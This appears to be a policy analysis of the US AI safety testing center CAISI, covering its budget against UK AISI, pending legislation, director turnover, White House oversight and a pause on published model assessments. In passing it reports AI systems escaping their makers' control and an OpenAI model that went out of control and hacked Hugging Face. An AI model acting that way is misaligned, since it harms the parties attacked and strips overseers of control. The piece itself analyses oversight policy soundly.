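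Part of the gap comes from how the two countries divide the work. UK AISI gives grants to outside researchers, while in the United States most such grants come from NSF and DARPA. Federal spending on AI safety research probably totaled between $40 million and $75 million in FY2026, much closer to the British figure. However, little of the money outside CAISI pays for testing new frontier models, so the United States is still far behind in the work both institutes do.

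IFP also compares the institutes by share of government spending. It calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain, which seems too high. The British government spends roughly $1.8 trillion a year and the US federal government $7 trillion. UK AISI, with a budget of $80 million, gets about $44 of every $1 million its government spends, while CAISI gets about $1.40. Matching the British share would take a little over $300 million a year. IFP must have used a larger budget for UK AISI or a narrower measure of British government spending.

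Even $300 million would be a poor target, because a large country doesn't need more tests of a model than a small one does, and each test costs about the same in both. Comparing budgets in dollars is therefore more useful than comparing them by share. IFP's estimate of $84 million is almost the same as the British budget, which seems to support it, but the figures agree partly because IFP checked its staffing numbers against those of UK AISI.

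### Twenty million or a hundred?

The main bill on the center's future is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on June 18, 2026. It would establish the center in law and authorize $20 million a year from FY2027 through FY2032. That is twice what the center could receive in FY2026 but $7 million less than the administration requested for FY2027.

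Obernolte himself called the amount "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year when the House Science Committee considered the bill on June 25, but then withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He conceded that nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needs. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, also supported a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, said she would have voted for $100 million, as reported in FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

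Members gave the center more to do but left the money for later. The House Science Committee lists three amendments, passed by voice vote, that added standards for AI agents, research on explainability and interpretability, and the study of AI systems that do AI research on their own. The center would struggle to do its existing tasks on IFP's limited budget, and this bill would give it $6 million less than that.

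The authorization would also be temporary. According to PRIA, a website that analyzes legislation, the section that creates the center would expire five years after the bill became law. If the bill became law in early 2027, the section would expire in early 2032, partway through the last fiscal year the bill covers.

The committee approved the bill unanimously, and AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) records no action after that. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. An earlier version expired the same way, so the center still has no law of its own. The committee had approved that version, a bill to establish such a center, in September 2024 with endorsements from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and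 Reliability Act* (2024).

### The case against a bigger center

AI companies can afford to pay for their own testing. In September 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, President Trump called for "tremendous self-policing" by the companies under a voluntary safety pact, ABC News reported. The administration hasn't said how it will check whether they comply.

Companies already do a lot of testing, and IFP assigns few of the center's staff to measuring general capabilities because industry is good at it. But a company that tests its own model also decides what to look for and what to tell the public, so outsiders can't judge whether a reassuring result comes from a safe model or an easy test. OpenAI seems to see some value in a government tester, since it has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. It may also prefer a voluntary center to a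 regulator.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone out of control and hacked Hugging Face, a company that provides open-source AI tools. At a House hearing that week, Obernolte said the incident underscored the urgency of the center's mission. The incident shows that companies' own precautions can fail, but it doesn't show that a larger center would have caught this failure in time.

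A second bill, backed by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have large developers hire independent auditors, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The center would license the auditors and receive their reports. Companies would pay for routine checks, but the center would need enough experts to judge the auditors' competence.

The Obernolte-Trahan bill also makes the fear that the center could become a regulator more credible. Under H.R. 9363, companies could choose whether to take part in testing and the center could not regulate them, according to Modern Action, a site that explains bills in plain language. By contrast, the Obernolte-Trahan bill would require developers to report accidents to the center, and they could face penalties of $1 million per violation. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes pushback from industry,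 including a complaint about the "aggressive auditing regime".

The complaint is about legal powers, though, and those don't come from the center's budget. Even with $100 million, the center couldn't delay a release without legal authority. If it licensed auditors, it could have real power over companies on a budget of only $10 million, but might use that power badly because it had too few staff. Members of Congress who want to prevent regulation can limit the center's powers and still pay for better tests.

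Duplication is a more practical concern. The June executive order told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop classified tests of hacking ability. Some officials thought this assigned CAISI's existing work to a new group, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. If the NSA builds a full set of cyber tests, Congress has less reason to fund another at CAISI.

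Some overlap is worth paying for, because a second team can catch the first team's mistakes. The NSA is also unlikely to write public advice for a software company that wants to test its own agent. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, argued in a June 26 letter for letting the two agencies work together, with the NSA contributing its cybersecurity expertise and the center its links with AI companies and outside researchers. IFP's model assumes a similar division for weapons risks, with the homeland security and energy departments sharing the work.

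The hardest objection to answer is that the center might not be able to hire enough people. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House committee in July that the experts the center needs could easily earn more at private companies. He wants them to come to Washington for "tours of duty", or limited periods of government service. He still supported more funding, because attracting them takes money.

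Even with more money, the center could struggle to hire enough experts. H.R. 9363 would cap the number of "critical technical experts" it could hire, and Obernolte withdrew an amendment that would have removed the cap. Researchers might also hesitate to leave well-paid jobs for an office that keeps losing its director. Growing to IFP's equipped size in a single year would require well over 100 new specialists, so growth over two or three years is more realistic. The $27 million in the FY2027 request could be the first step.

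### Two directors in four months

In April 2026, the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead the center, then removed him four days into the job. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), a California Democrat, wrote that many people attributed the removal to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. The Defense Department had earlier declared the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes.

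What happened to Burns next is less clear. ABC News reported that officials had fired him, but Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, withdrew an earlier statement that he would leave the center.

His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) reported that nobody gave a reason. Since then the head of NIST has also served as the center's acting director.

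It may be reasonable to object to appointing somebody from a company whose models the center tests, but almost everyone with experience of testing frontier models has worked for, been paid by or collaborated with an AI company. Requiring such people to stay out of decisions about their former employers would deal with the conflict and do less harm than excluding them. If the administration rejected Burns because it disliked Anthropic in particular, that would be a more serious problem, since the center is supposed to judge every company's models by the same standards.

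### Who gives the orders?

The center formally belongs to the Commerce Department, but two White House officials have helped run it since about April 2026, when Lutnick invited Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to manage it with him. Reuters reported this in October, citing The Information, a technology news site. The administration was then planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

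A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. That explanation is plausible after the confusion of the spring and summer, when the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department were all making decisions about frontier models. Moving the center's leaders would include them in the meetings where officials decide what to do about a dangerous model.

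By November, two former government officials had told the Associated Press that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may be a looser version of the October plan. An informal arrangement is easy to set up and reverse, but it leaves no clear record of who gave an instruction. If a test result disappeared from a report, Congress might have trouble finding out whether the center, the Commerce Department or the White House had removed it.

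The move might not even settle who is in charge. In October President Trump also made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar, responsible for coordinating federal work on AI. The center's officials could now receive requests from Lutnick, Kratsios, Cairncross and Clayton.

### A halt with exceptions

On June 9, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the executive order. Gizmodo noted that the center was still expected to test models and work with other agencies. The officials were concerned that people might misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

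Yet on July 17, more than five weeks later, CAISI (2026) published its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on its own website. The appendix also gives some of the center's findings about American models, including Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent, GPT-5.5 scored 41 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent.

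Most likely, the order was aimed at separate reports on American models, or officials made exceptions for Chinese ones. Anyone could already download GLM-5.2, and an assessment of it reveals no American company's secrets. The assessment also serves the administration's aim of persuading people to choose American AI. Alternatively, officials may have relaxed the order in July. Three weeks earlier, Budd had asked them to let the center publish as much as possible and had praised its reports on Chinese models.

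Even the reports on Chinese models became narrower. In August Khanna asked Lutnick why the center had stopped publishing information about the models' propaganda and censorship. The GLM-5.2 assessment fits his description. It covers general capabilities, hacking, agent security and safeguards, but has no section on political content. In 2025, by contrast, the center tested DeepSeek's models for Chinese government narratives.

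ABC News' statement in November that the center had stopped publishing its research is therefore not accurate for the summer. It may be accurate for the autumn, since the center's latest known assessments of particular models date from July. The draft guidance on uplift that followed on November 24 covered methods and did not assess any company's model.

In May the Commerce Department also removed a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for documents on the White House's unpublished testing framework and reached an agreement with the government in September, but that the administration then declined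 to hand over the most important ones.

### Influence and independence

Critics of the new arrangement fear that the White House could change or bury the center's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make these decisions. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (June 2026), from the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, argues that the administration is susceptible to outside interests, which undermines trust in its ability to oversee AI risks.

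Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Kratsios, one of the officials due to supervise its leaders, has told Congress that it needs more resources. But the administration requested $27 million for the center before the plan to move its officials became public, and only Congress can appropriate the money. Prominence might help more with access to unreleased models, because a company will probably take a request more seriously if the president's staff supports it.

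The White House removed a director of the center and restricted what the center could publish, but there is no public evidence that anybody altered its test scores. Both actions came while the center was still fully inside the Commerce Department, whose secretary is also a political appointee, so bringing the officials back from the White House would not be enough to make the center independent.

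UK AISI is also part of a government ministry, yet it has published detailed results on American models, including some that companies might have preferred to keep quiet. Congress could give CAISI similar independence by setting a fixed term for its director and requiring it to publish its results after a set delay unless an official gives a security reason in writing. Its staff could still brief the White House every day.

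### What outsiders lose

Published results help people check a company's claims and judge whether they can rely on a model's refusals. Z.ai ranked its GLM-5.2 model between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. The center found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test that could not have been in the model's training data. The center also found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but never refused in ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step.

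Researchers can also check the center's work. Its staff disclosed that the mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a special prompt from Z.ai, and that the scores they measure on a common programming test tend to be lower than other evaluators'. A laboratory that got different results would know where to look for the cause. An error in a secret report can go unnoticed until it leads to a bad decision.

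Test results can usually be published even when the questions have to stay secret. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, the center described its private tests for hijacking and biology and reported the results without printing the questions. Results that reveal an unfixed flaw may need more protection, but delaying publication by a few weeks or months would usually be enough.

Under the June order, the NSA's director decides when to share the classified assessments with developers and researchers. Foreign governments and companies that don't see them have to trust the US government's judgment or test the models themselves, which few of them can afford.

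Secrecy could also undermine the administration's goal of getting the world to use American AI. In an August letter, a group of senators warned that opaque, case-by-case restrictions on American models would make Chinese ones look more predictable, and asked for a clear public framework to give industry and allies confidence in American technology (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). A hospital in Japan, for example, can run GLM-5.2 on its own computers and read the center's 21 pages on the model's weaknesses. If it is considering a new American model instead, it may have only the company's assurance that the model is safe, and no published rule on when Washington might cut off access.
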